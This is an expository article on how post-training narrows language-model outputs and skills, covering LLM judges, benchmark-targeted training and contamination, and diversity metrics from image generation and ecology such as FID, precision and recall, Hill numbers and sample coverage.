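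Other open models show a similar pattern. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 along several training routes, including some that skip supervised fine-tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites it as finding that much of the loss happens during supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can raise or lower diversity towards the level of the target data, so the choice of examples probably matters a lot. One Olmo 3 route used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models.

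In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The chat format may also contribute to the sameness. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues find that the markers separating a user's turn from the model's reply make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. Typicality bias probably contributes to narrowing during preference training, but it can't be the whole cause.

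### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, their study of repeated answers to open-ended questions, Jiang and colleagues also found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for answers from different models. DeepSeek-V3 and a GPT-4o model, which come from unrelated companies, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, which is less surprising because Alibaba developed both.

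The lower end of that range matches the typical similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers expressing different ideas, so it is not evidence of shared ideas. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and counted the models they came from, which averaged about 8 of the 25. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinct style and about 22 if the answers were fully mixed, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

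In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues replicated the finding that individual models repeat themselves. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original finding. Time, the original paper's main example, was among the least varied topics.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the main idea of each answer, to avoid relying on similarity scores. On average, the most common idea for a topic accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. Across all the models together, the effective number of ideas per topic was only 3.3.

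### Judges that see one answer at a time

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters to produce training data and to rank finished models. Jiang and colleagues tested how well such judges match people on open-ended questions. They collected 18,750 quality ratings and 12,500 pairwise preferences from people, with 25 judging each item. They then compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

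Part of the drop in correlation is statistical. When answers differ little in quality, a judge has little variation to track, so the correlation falls even if the judge's errors are no larger. Average ratings are also noisier when people disagree. Jiang and colleagues' practical concern still stands, because if a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, training can favor the higher-scoring one and drop the other.

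Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether a judge favours predictable writing because its own training made its writing predictable. They used seven checkpoints from two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The checkpoints wrote 1,389 usable short stories, and each also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. After post-training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, as measured by an outside model, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less.

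Post-training hardly changed the judges' preference for the more predictable story when they were asked which of two was better. No judge's estimated preference grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair. These are small models, so the result may not hold for the judges that leading developers use, but it does not support the idea that post-training gives judges a strong preference for typical writing.

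Each judge had to choose which was "more creative", a story or the same words in random order. Both base models passed, but every trained judge failed, and one Zephyr checkpoint chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. The trained judges all passed when asked which was "better" instead. Rewarding what a small judge calls creative may therefore not reward variety at all.

Judges also miss problems when they have nothing to compare an answer with. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to avoid something trivial, such as commas, and found that the answers became much less thorough. Quality seemed to fall by only 3.5% when a judge scored each answer alone, but by 23% when the same judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side.

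Leaderboards based on votes usually compare only one answer from each model at a time. Suppose model A always tells the same good joke, while model B tells ten jokes equally often. One of B's jokes is as good as A's, and the other nine each win 48% of votes against A's joke. B then wins 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 48% = 48.2% of the votes and ranks below A. Voters would discover that A repeats itself only if they asked again, and even then the ballot has no place to record it. LLM judges have the same limitation unless someone shows them several answers from one model together.

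### What the training logs show

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) extends this argument to the measurements developers watch during training. As a model collapses onto a few good answers, its reward rises, its KL divergence from the starting model levels off, and each output still scores well. Bajaj infers this by applying a general definition of undetected failure to mode collapse, without running a training experiment. The measured case the paper cites, in which accuracy stayed flat while diversity fell 6.5-fold, comes from deployed systems.

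If a model starts with ten equally likely good answers and training collapses it onto one, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If another model starts with wrong answers 90% of the time, and training removes them while keeping all the good answers in the same proportions, its divergence is also 2.3 nats. A developer who sees a rising reward and a divergence of 2.3 can't tell the harmful change from the useful one.

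Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that go unnoticed because nobody has set up the right measurement. Mode collapse seems to be the second kind. Reinforcement learning often already generates several answers to each prompt, so a developer could compare them with little extra work.

### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

Raters may choose typical answers because those answers are better, and some of the variety that training removes is error. Base models often ramble or ignore the request, so their outputs vary in ways nobody wants. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality. With the Zephyr models, their methods also broke so many stories that they could not make a clean comparison. The fall from 45.4% to 10.8% in the Tulu experiment therefore overstates the loss of good poems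 by some unknown amount.

For questions with many correct answers, however, error can't explain the narrowing. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. Across 40 such questions, other prompts produced more of the valid answers and almost every answer was still correct, so the models could produce valid answers they had been leaving out.

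Variety can also be useful for later training. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems each, then trained three small models on them. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%. Training on more varied problems raised it to between 34% and 38%, depending on the prompt. The loss of range lowered an ordinary benchmark score here, but only for the models trained on the problems.

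### Recovering variety and what it costs

Verbalized Sampling, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. A typical request is for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a plain request. People who compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed the difference:

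| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| List of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| List with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilities are essential because they let the model reproduce its original distribution, but an independent test gives little support for this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a simple request for all the answers to a question. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the simple request, 87.2% when that request also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered slightly more when the simple request also asked for probabilities (93.8% against 92.4%),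 but less with the original prompt (89.3%).

The paper's abstract reports gains without a loss of accuracy or safety, but the basic method lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. Versions that added step-by-step thinking or several turns of conversation avoided this loss in larger models and sometimes improved quality. An LLM judge graded quality one output at a time. Longer lists also reduced quality, and writing five answers when the user needs one takes more time and computation.

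Rewording the request is easier. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest versions cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Nobody measured whether the new metaphors were good.

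*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several training methods that can address the information missing from comparisons. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) selects high-quality but rare answers as training examples, which requires looking at several answers to the same prompt. Spectrum Tuning trains on a varied set of valid outputs, and CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness. Any method that favours rare answers needs a reliable test of quality, because nonsensical answers are rare too. If that test favours typical answers, as the original raters did, it may reject some of the alternatives the method is meant to keep.

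## Can training towards a benchmark narrow what a model is good at?

A model can also narrow by getting worse at whole kinds of task, even if its answers to any one request stay just as varied. Training aimed at a popular benchmark could cause this, because it uses training time that could have gone to other skills and changes weights that all skills share.

### Practising for a test without seeing it

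A developer can train for a benchmark without having its questions. If the benchmark consists of school word problems, another model can write a hundred thousand similar problems with solutions, and the developer can train on those. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the term "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without seeing its test set, and "benchleaking" for test questions getting into the training data.

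To find leaked benchmark questions, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes searching the models' training data for 8-grams (sequences of eight consecutive words or tokens) that also appear in the questions, and notes that this misses paraphrases and translations. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also looks for paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods, and it removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total. But it treats "style overlap" with a benchmark as harmless. This makes sense for catching leaks, because a new problem in a familiar format reveals nothing about the test questions, but it doesn't prevent benchmaxxing with new problems written in the benchmark's style.

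Filters meant to remove leaked test questions from training data often miss reworded copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for examples that share a test question's task or solution but not its wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, the basic Python benchmark, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. No single published leak filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

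The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something about this type of puzzle beyond the answers to the ones it trained on. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but it had little room to fall, because Olmo 3 started at only 28% and random guessing would score about 24%.

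Training on the texts in Olmo's data that were most similar to MuSR puzzles, excluding duplicates, barely changed MuSR scores. But none of those texts was really a MuSR-like puzzle, so the result doesn't show how training on newly written puzzles of the same type would affect scores.

### When is a gap a loss?

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, compared training on synthetic, benchmark-like problems with training on the test set itself, using models of several sizes. They found that the synthetic problems could inflate the benchmark score as much as the test set did. Their measure, the Inflation Score, uses a second set of questions that requires a similar level of ability but that the training doesn't target. If B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on this held-out set, then

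Inflation Score = (B − H with the added data) − (B − H without it).

The researchers also rewrote GSM8K's school maths word problems as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. Benchmaxxed models did substantially worse on the rewritten problems, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark. An audit of 46 open-weight models found similar patterns. To detect training data aimed at a benchmark, the researchers compared gradients, which show how an example would change a model's weights. This method was imperfect but worked better than comparing embeddings.

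A high Inflation Score doesn't by itself mean that a model has lost a skill. These three invented cases have the same score:

| Change in benchmark accuracy | Change in held-out accuracy | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|
| +12 points | +2 points | 10 |
| +10 points | 0 | 10 |
| +4 points | −6 points | 10 |

Only the model whose held-out accuracy fell has narrowed. The other two have become more uneven, because one skill improved more than another. A lower score on Factory-GSM than on GSM8K is ambiguous in the same way, since the model could still be doing better on Factory-GSM than it did before training.

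To show narrowing, researchers have to test the same model on skills outside the benchmark, before and after training, and find losses too large to be chance. They also need to rule out formatting problems, because a model that stops following the requested format can fail a task it can still do. If other skills don't change, comparing the model with a copy trained for equally long on broader data would show what the developer gave up by specialising.

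### Better at SWE-bench, worse at other coding?

Programming offers some before-and-after evidence. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from 12 Python projects, and a model solves an issue if its code changes pass the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that developers can hardly avoid training on such widely used public code. Developers have also built many models to do well on this benchmark.

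Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models that other developers had trained on records of agents resolving software issues. They built three new tests from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models had to write the missing body of a method (a function belonging to a class), complete a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one. If the training had improved coding in general, it should have raised scores on these tests too. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, uses self-contained programming problems. The table shows the change in score from each starting model, in percentage points.

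| Model | SWE-bench | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
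| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. But OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, which had the largest losses, sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Without those two models, 11 scores fell and 9 rose, which is weak evidence of a general decline. By task, six of the seven models got better at writing methods, but six got worse at completing them and six at repairing them.

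Each model had one attempt at each of the 359 Django test items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and many of the smaller changes could be noise. The drops of 5.6 to 7.2 points in repair scores for three of the 32-billion-parameter models are more suggestive. But all three are measured against the same baseline score, so if the starting model scored unusually high by chance, all three drops would look larger than they really are. The models also worked without the tools they had learned to use.

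Shibaev and colleagues found larger losses in their own training runs. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to complete Django methods raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7% but cut its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%. Each of six models improved on the one task it was trained on, but 13 of their 18 other scores fell. Some of the decline was again a formatting problem, at least in a smaller model that had overfitted to the output format for completion.

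Training for SWE-bench can also improve other skills. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 13,000 records of agents solving software issues in *daVinci-Env*. The smaller model reached 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose from 61.4% to 90.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 58.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500. Its score on MMLU, the broad exam benchmark, stayed at 83.6%. Neither model's score fell on any of the nine other benchmarks.

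Fu and colleagues began with raw pretrained models, so some of the gains may come from learning to answer questions in the expected form. By contrast, most models in the Django study came from versions that could already follow instructions. The breadth of the training data may also matter. Fu and colleagues' collection covers 12,800 code repositories, while the R2E-Gym subset they list for comparison covers 10. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when models differ greatly in ability, the stronger ones tend to do better on most coding tasks.

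Even a real loss may be worth accepting, since a company that wants software issues fixed could gain about 30 points from one of these models and use another for code completion. Specialisation does more harm when someone chooses a model by its SWE-bench score and then uses it for different work. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), a companion article to the Django study, recommends trying several models on one's own daily tasks.

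### Does broader training data help?

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, tried to isolate the effect of the training data. They trained four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. Two copies got varied data throughout, with different schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The other two got narrower data for the first half of training and varied data for the second.

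The researchers then examined the spectrum of each weight matrix, which describes how the matrix's strength is spread across directions. The table shows the share of matrices whose spectra fell within a range that earlier work associates with good training.

| Training | Share of matrices in the range |
|---|---|
| Varied data | 78.6% |
| Varied data, learning rate kept high | 61.2% |
| First half: a tenth of the data, repeated ten times | 81.3% |
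| First half: data rewritten in commoner words and standard forms | 77.2% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that repetition does little lasting damage but that removing unusual forms has a persistent effect. On this measure the effect is tiny, since the gap between 78.6% and 77.2% is three of the model's 224 large matrices (seven in each of 32 layers). They also found irregularities in the deeper layers. But they report no task scores for these four runs, so the experiment can't show that any skill declined. Also, neither kind of narrow data was aimed at an actual benchmark.

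In a separate experiment that did measure performance, the statistic moved in the wrong direction. Removing duplicated instructions from an image-and-text model's training data lowered the share of matrices in the range from 61.6% to 58.9%, but scores improved in four of five benchmark groups.

The paper's comparison of released models shows uneven performance more clearly. AndesVL-4B scored 96.0% on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, slightly above Qwen3-VL-4B's 95.3%. On MathVision, which tests mathematics with pictures, it scored 27.1%, well below Qwen3-VL-4B's 51.6%. But these are different finished models, so the gap doesn't show that AndesVL lost mathematical ability during training.

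*Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) offers better evidence that broad data helps. It measures the diversity of training examples by the entropy of the gradients they produce. This measure correlated at about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks in mathematics and in judging whether one statement follows from another.

### Unevenness inside a benchmark

A single benchmark can also conceal uneven skills, because common kinds of question outweigh rare ones in the average. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of this called HARMONY. They sort a benchmark's questions into k clusters according to how similar the model's predictions are. If cluster i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, and its overall accuracy is μ, the cluster gets a weight

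pᵢ = wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²) / Z,

where Z makes the weights add up to one. A cluster loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average, and b sets how quickly. The researchers set b to 1.4826 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their own median, or to 0.02 if that is larger. HARMONY is then the entropy of the weights divided by its maximum:

HARMONY = −(1/ln k) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

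The following invented results all have an average of 70%:

| Accuracy in four clusters | Share of questions in each | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 25% each | 1.00 |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 25% each | 0.79 |
| 90%, 90%, 50%, 50% | 25% each | 1.00 |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 |

HARMONY detects the single weak cluster but does not detect the unevenness when two clusters score 90% and two score 50%, because all four are then equally far from the average. It can also be low for a model that is equally skilled in every topic if one topic dominates the benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend it to accompany the results for individual clusters, which show where the model is strong or weak.

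The researchers applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. They then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. A PubMedQA score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. But the researchers removed a larger share of questions, up to half, from benchmarks with lower HARMONY, so some of the difference in stability may reflect the larger cuts.

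Larger models had less even accuracy across clusters in the Qwen and Llama families, but more even accuracy in the Gemma and OLMo families. In two OLMo 2 models measured during pretraining, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily while average accuracy changed only slightly. Repeated measurements like these could help detect narrowing, but only if accuracy is also tracked for each of a fixed set of clusters, because HARMONY can fall when accuracy on one cluster improves as well as when it declines.

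### What developers have reason to train

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models the incentives as a game. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score its tests, and a developer then builds the model it expects to score best. Society benefits from performance on all tasks, weighted by their importance. The paper proves that for any fixed, public set of tests that leaves out some tasks, the omitted tasks and importance weights can be such that the developer's best choice is not the best for society. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

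Suppose a model has two equally important skills, a and b, and limited capacity requires a² + b² to be at most 1. If the public test covers only the first skill, a developer who wants to maximize the test score chooses a = 1 and b = 0, so the average across both skills is 0.5. An even split would give about 0.71 on each.

Now suppose the evaluator draws one test at random from a private collection. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance the test will cover the second skill, the best choice is a = 0.97 and b = 0.24, which raises the average of the two to 0.61. At 50%, the best choice is the even split. Random selection can encourage the developer to train the second skill even if the evaluator has no test for it, as long as the developer believes the evaluator might have one.

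The effect weakens over repeated rounds, because each published test reveals more about what the evaluator measures. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with eight skills estimated from results on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, and gave the evaluator tests for only four of them. The loss to society kept growing if the evaluator never changed its mix of tests, but peaked and then fell if the evaluator kept shifting the mix towards neglected areas.

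The simulation and the example both assume that skills compete for a fixed capacity. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that training for one benchmark can improve other skills, so a developer who trains for a narrow test may broaden the model by accident. The losses in the Django study suggest that some coding skills compete, at least when a small model trains on a single kind of task.

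## Which measurements can see a missing tail?

A language model can lose most of its rarest words while its usual scores improve. *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) reports this for ELF, a family of continuous diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a random embedding, which is a list of numbers, at every position in a text. It refines all the embeddings together, here over about 32 steps, and turns them into words only at the last step.

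Yang and Pan generated 1,000 texts with each of three ELF models and sorted the words into bands by Zipf frequency, a logarithmic scale of how common a word is. A word at 7 on this scale makes up about 1% of English text, a word at 4 occurs about ten times per million words, and a word at 2 occurs about once per ten million. They did the same with human-written passages from ELF's training collection that were held out of training. The table shows each band's share of all words for ELF-L, the largest model.

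| Zipf frequency | Human text | ELF-L | ELF-L relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and above | 20.38% | 21.02% | 1.03 |
| 5 to 7 | 46.20% | 48.13% | 1.04 |
| 4 to 5 | 21.27% | 22.64% | 1.06 |
| 3 to 4 | 8.12% | 5.82% | 0.72 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.51% | 0.80% | 0.32 |
| Below 2 | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| Not a real word | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

Moderately common words and invented ones replaced the missing rare words. One generated summary called the new president of Barcelona "Neyll". A larger model didn't help. The rarest band's share was 0.27% with 105 million parameters and 0.26% with 652 million.

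The usual checks would not have revealed this. When the smallest model took 64 steps instead of 16, its generative perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, even though repetition of four-word sequences rose twelvefold. Predictable text scores better on generative perplexity, and rare words are hard to predict.

Word entropy looked normal too. Yang and Pan explain that common words dominate it. Entropy also depends only on how often each word occurs in the sample. In a text of 1,000 words, any word that occurs once adds (ln 1000)/1000, or about 0.007 nats, whether it is a technical term, an everyday word or an invented one like "Neyll". A model can swap its rare words for everyday or invented ones without lowering its entropy.

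### Why the rare words disappeared

At each step, ELF predicts the finished embedding at every position, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If a common word has a 60% chance of belonging at some position and a rare word has 40%, a model that samples would write the rare word four times in ten. But the weighted average is always nearer to the common word, and the next step starts from there. By the last step, the effective number of candidates per position is only 1.02 to 1.05, so raising the temperature at that point changes little.

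Yang and Pan tested this explanation. When they gave ELF's final step clean embeddings of human text, it recovered the correct word at all 124,212 positions, so that step was not causing the loss. They then added noise to human text and had the model refine it once. This removed 7% of the rare words where the strongest competing word had little probability, and 92% where it had the most. GPT-2, which samples its words one by one, produced between zero and 1.27 times the human share of rare words depending only on the sampling settings, while ELF never exceeded 0.65 times that share at any setting.

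Yang and Pan's remedy, GRAFT, stops partway through generation and looks for rare words that still have at least 8% probability but are less likely than a more common word. It locks up to 32 of them in place over several rounds, then generates the whole text around them. Across four models, this raised the share of words below 4 on the Zipf scale from 0.42–0.77 times the human level to 0.82–1.10 times, but generation took 2.2 times as long. One model, LangFlow, first overshot to 1.25 and needed a lower setting. Scattering rare words at random could also inflate this share, so Yang and Pan checked with a separate model that the added words fitted their context about as well as rare words in human text do.

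Comparing frequency bands takes little text because each band pools thousands of words. In 100,000 words of human text, about 860 should come from the rarest band, so a model that produced only 260 would stand out. A sample that size is too small to show whether a model has lost one particular word that occurs once in ten million, and the comparison does not reveal which words are missing. It also does not measure the range of ideas, since a model could use rare words at the human rate and still tell the same story every time.

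### Quality and variety in generated images

Researchers working on image generators had to separate quality from variety years earlier. Their standard score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), uses an image classifier called Inception to turn each real and generated image into a list of features. It then fits a multivariate bell curve to each set and measures how far apart the two curves are:

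FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ stands for a set's average features, Σ for its covariance matrix, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the spread. If the real images have a spread of 1, a generator with a spread of 0.5 and another with a spread of 1.5 both get 0.25. The narrow generator leaves out much of the real range and the wide one adds images from outside it, but FID gives them the same score.

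In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) described two generators of handwritten digits with similar FIDs, 32 and 29. One drew realistic images of only some digits, while the other drew poor images that seemed to cover all ten. The researchers proposed reporting both precision, which measures how much of the generated distribution lies within the real one, and recall, which measures how much of the real distribution the generator covers.

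To compute them, Sajjadi and colleagues sorted all the images into 20 clusters. If P and Q are a cluster's shares of the real and generated images, then for any positive number λ

precision = Σ min(λP, Q) and recall = Σ min(P, Q/λ),

and varying λ traces a curve of trade-offs. Suppose the real images fall equally into two clusters and the generator uses only one of them. At λ = 2, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. With so few clusters, however, a rare kind of image can disappear without any effect on recall if it shares a cluster with common ones.

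In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues replaced the clusters with balls. They drew a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. The researchers used 50,000 images from each set.

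BigGAN, a well-known image generator of the time, had good FID scores for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Real photographs of lemons don't vary much, so a generator can miss most of that variation with little effect on its FID. Two versions of a face generator also had nearly equal FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and nearly all of the other's faces were of low quality.

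According to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026), FID is still the most widely used score. Some researchers now compute the same distance with DINOv2, a newer image network, or add other measures, such as precision and recall or the similar pair density and coverage. Vashist and colleagues think FID is no longer useful for ranking the best models. They compared random subsets of the ImageNet photographs with the full set of 1.2 million. A subset of 10,000 scored 4.13, and one of 50,000 scored 0.85. The score was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the subset, so 100,000 real photographs should score about 0.4.

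Two generators whose training included a loss based on this distance already score 0.39 with 100,000 images. In one, JiT-H, FID improved from 1.65 to 0.39 while recall fell from 0.40 to 0.33. The new version also generates an image in one step instead of 99, which may be why recall fell. In the other generator, recall rose from 0.35 to 0.42, so training on the score doesn't always reduce variety.

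Precision and recall also have faults. When Vashist and colleagues added noise to 5,000 images until the damage was visible, precision stayed at 1.00 because the damaged images still fell inside the balls. Results also depend on the size of the balls. For one model, recall rose from 0.44 to 0.70 when the balls reached the third-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest. In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran six such pairs of metrics through 14 simple artificial tests, one of which removed nine of ten clusters from the synthetic data. Every metric failed many of the tests.

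Recall can also miss a thinning tail. A real image counts as covered if a single generated image is close enough, so recall may stay the same even if the model generates that kind of image a hundred times less often.

Vashist and colleagues propose using the distances themselves. Their Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one, so lower is better. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92), but DiT-XL/2 has a clearly better Chamfer-Coverage, at 53.9 against 62.6. As an average, the score gets only about 1% worse if the distance doubles for 1% of the real images. Sorting the individual distances is more useful here, because it shows which real images the generator comes least close to. The average also improves as the generated set grows (from 10.57 to 9.56 when Vashist and colleagues went from 10,000 to 50,000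 real photographs), so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

### Hill numbers

When outputs fall into distinct categories, such as physicists or types of proof, researchers can measure diversity as ecologists do with species. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where pᵢ is the share of category i. At order 0, every category counts once however rare it is, so D₀ is the number of categories. The formula has no value at order 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of the entropy, which is the effective number from the metaphor example. At order 2 it equals 1/Σpᵢ².

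Suppose a model gives three common kinds of answer with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, and ten rare kinds with 1% each. The table compares this model with two altered versions, one in which each rare answer is a tenth as likely and one in which the rare answers never appear. In both versions, the lost probability goes to the common answers in proportion to their original probabilities.

| | Original | Rare answers at 0.1% each | Rare answers gone |
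|---|---|---|---|
| D₀ | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| D₁ | 4.05 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| D₂ | 2.85 | 2.36 | 2.31 |

D₀ falls by 77% when the tail disappears but does not change when the tail only thins. D₁ falls substantially in both cases. D₂ falls by just 19% when the tail disappears, because squaring the probabilities gives rare outcomes almost no weight. A researcher who reports all three can distinguish a lost tail from a change among the common answers.

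That works only if the sample is large enough. On average, 100 answers would include about six of the ten rare kinds if they came from the original model, and about one if they came from the thinned model. The observed D₀ therefore depends on the number of answers sampled, much as pass@k depends on k. D₂ needs the fewest answers because it depends mostly on common kinds, which appear quickly. D₁ needs more answers than D₂ but fewer than D₀, and estimates of it from small samples are usually too low.

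### Comparing equally complete samples

Drawing the same number of answers from each model favours the less varied model. A hundred answers may include nearly everything a repetitive model produces but miss most of a varied model's range. Ecologists deal with this by estimating sample coverage, the total probability of the categories already in the sample.

The estimate relies on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Take a sample of n items, remove one at random, and ask whether its category is absent from the rest. This happens only if the category occurred exactly once, so the chance is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories that occur once. That is also roughly the chance that the next item will be new. A refined version by the ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost also uses f₂, the number of categories that occur twice:

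coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

In most large samples the last factor is close to 1, so coverage is about 1 − f₁/n.

*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) uses beetle counts from two forest sites. The sample from the second-growth site, where the forest had grown back, contained 976 beetles of 140 species, of which 70 occurred once and 17 twice. The sample from the old-growth site contained 237 beetles of 112 species, of which 84 occurred once and 10 twice. The formula gives a coverage of 92.8% for the second-growth sample and 64.6% for the old-growth one.

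To compare them, one can cut the larger sample down at random and calculate how many species would remain on average, a procedure known as rarefaction. The result depends heavily on where one stops cutting:

| Comparison | Second-growth species | Old-growth species |
|---|---|---|
| All the beetles | 140 | 112 |
| Equal size (237 beetles each) | 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage (64.6% each) | 31 | 112 |

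The old-growth forest has 1.6 times as many species as the second-growth forest at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage, although the raw counts make the second-growth forest look richer. A few species are so common at the second-growth site that 55 beetles are enough to reach 64.6% coverage. Chao and Jost prefer equal coverage because it preserves ratios of diversity. A community made up of two equally diverse communities with no species in common comes out twice as diverse as either one at equal coverage, but not necessarily at equal sample size.

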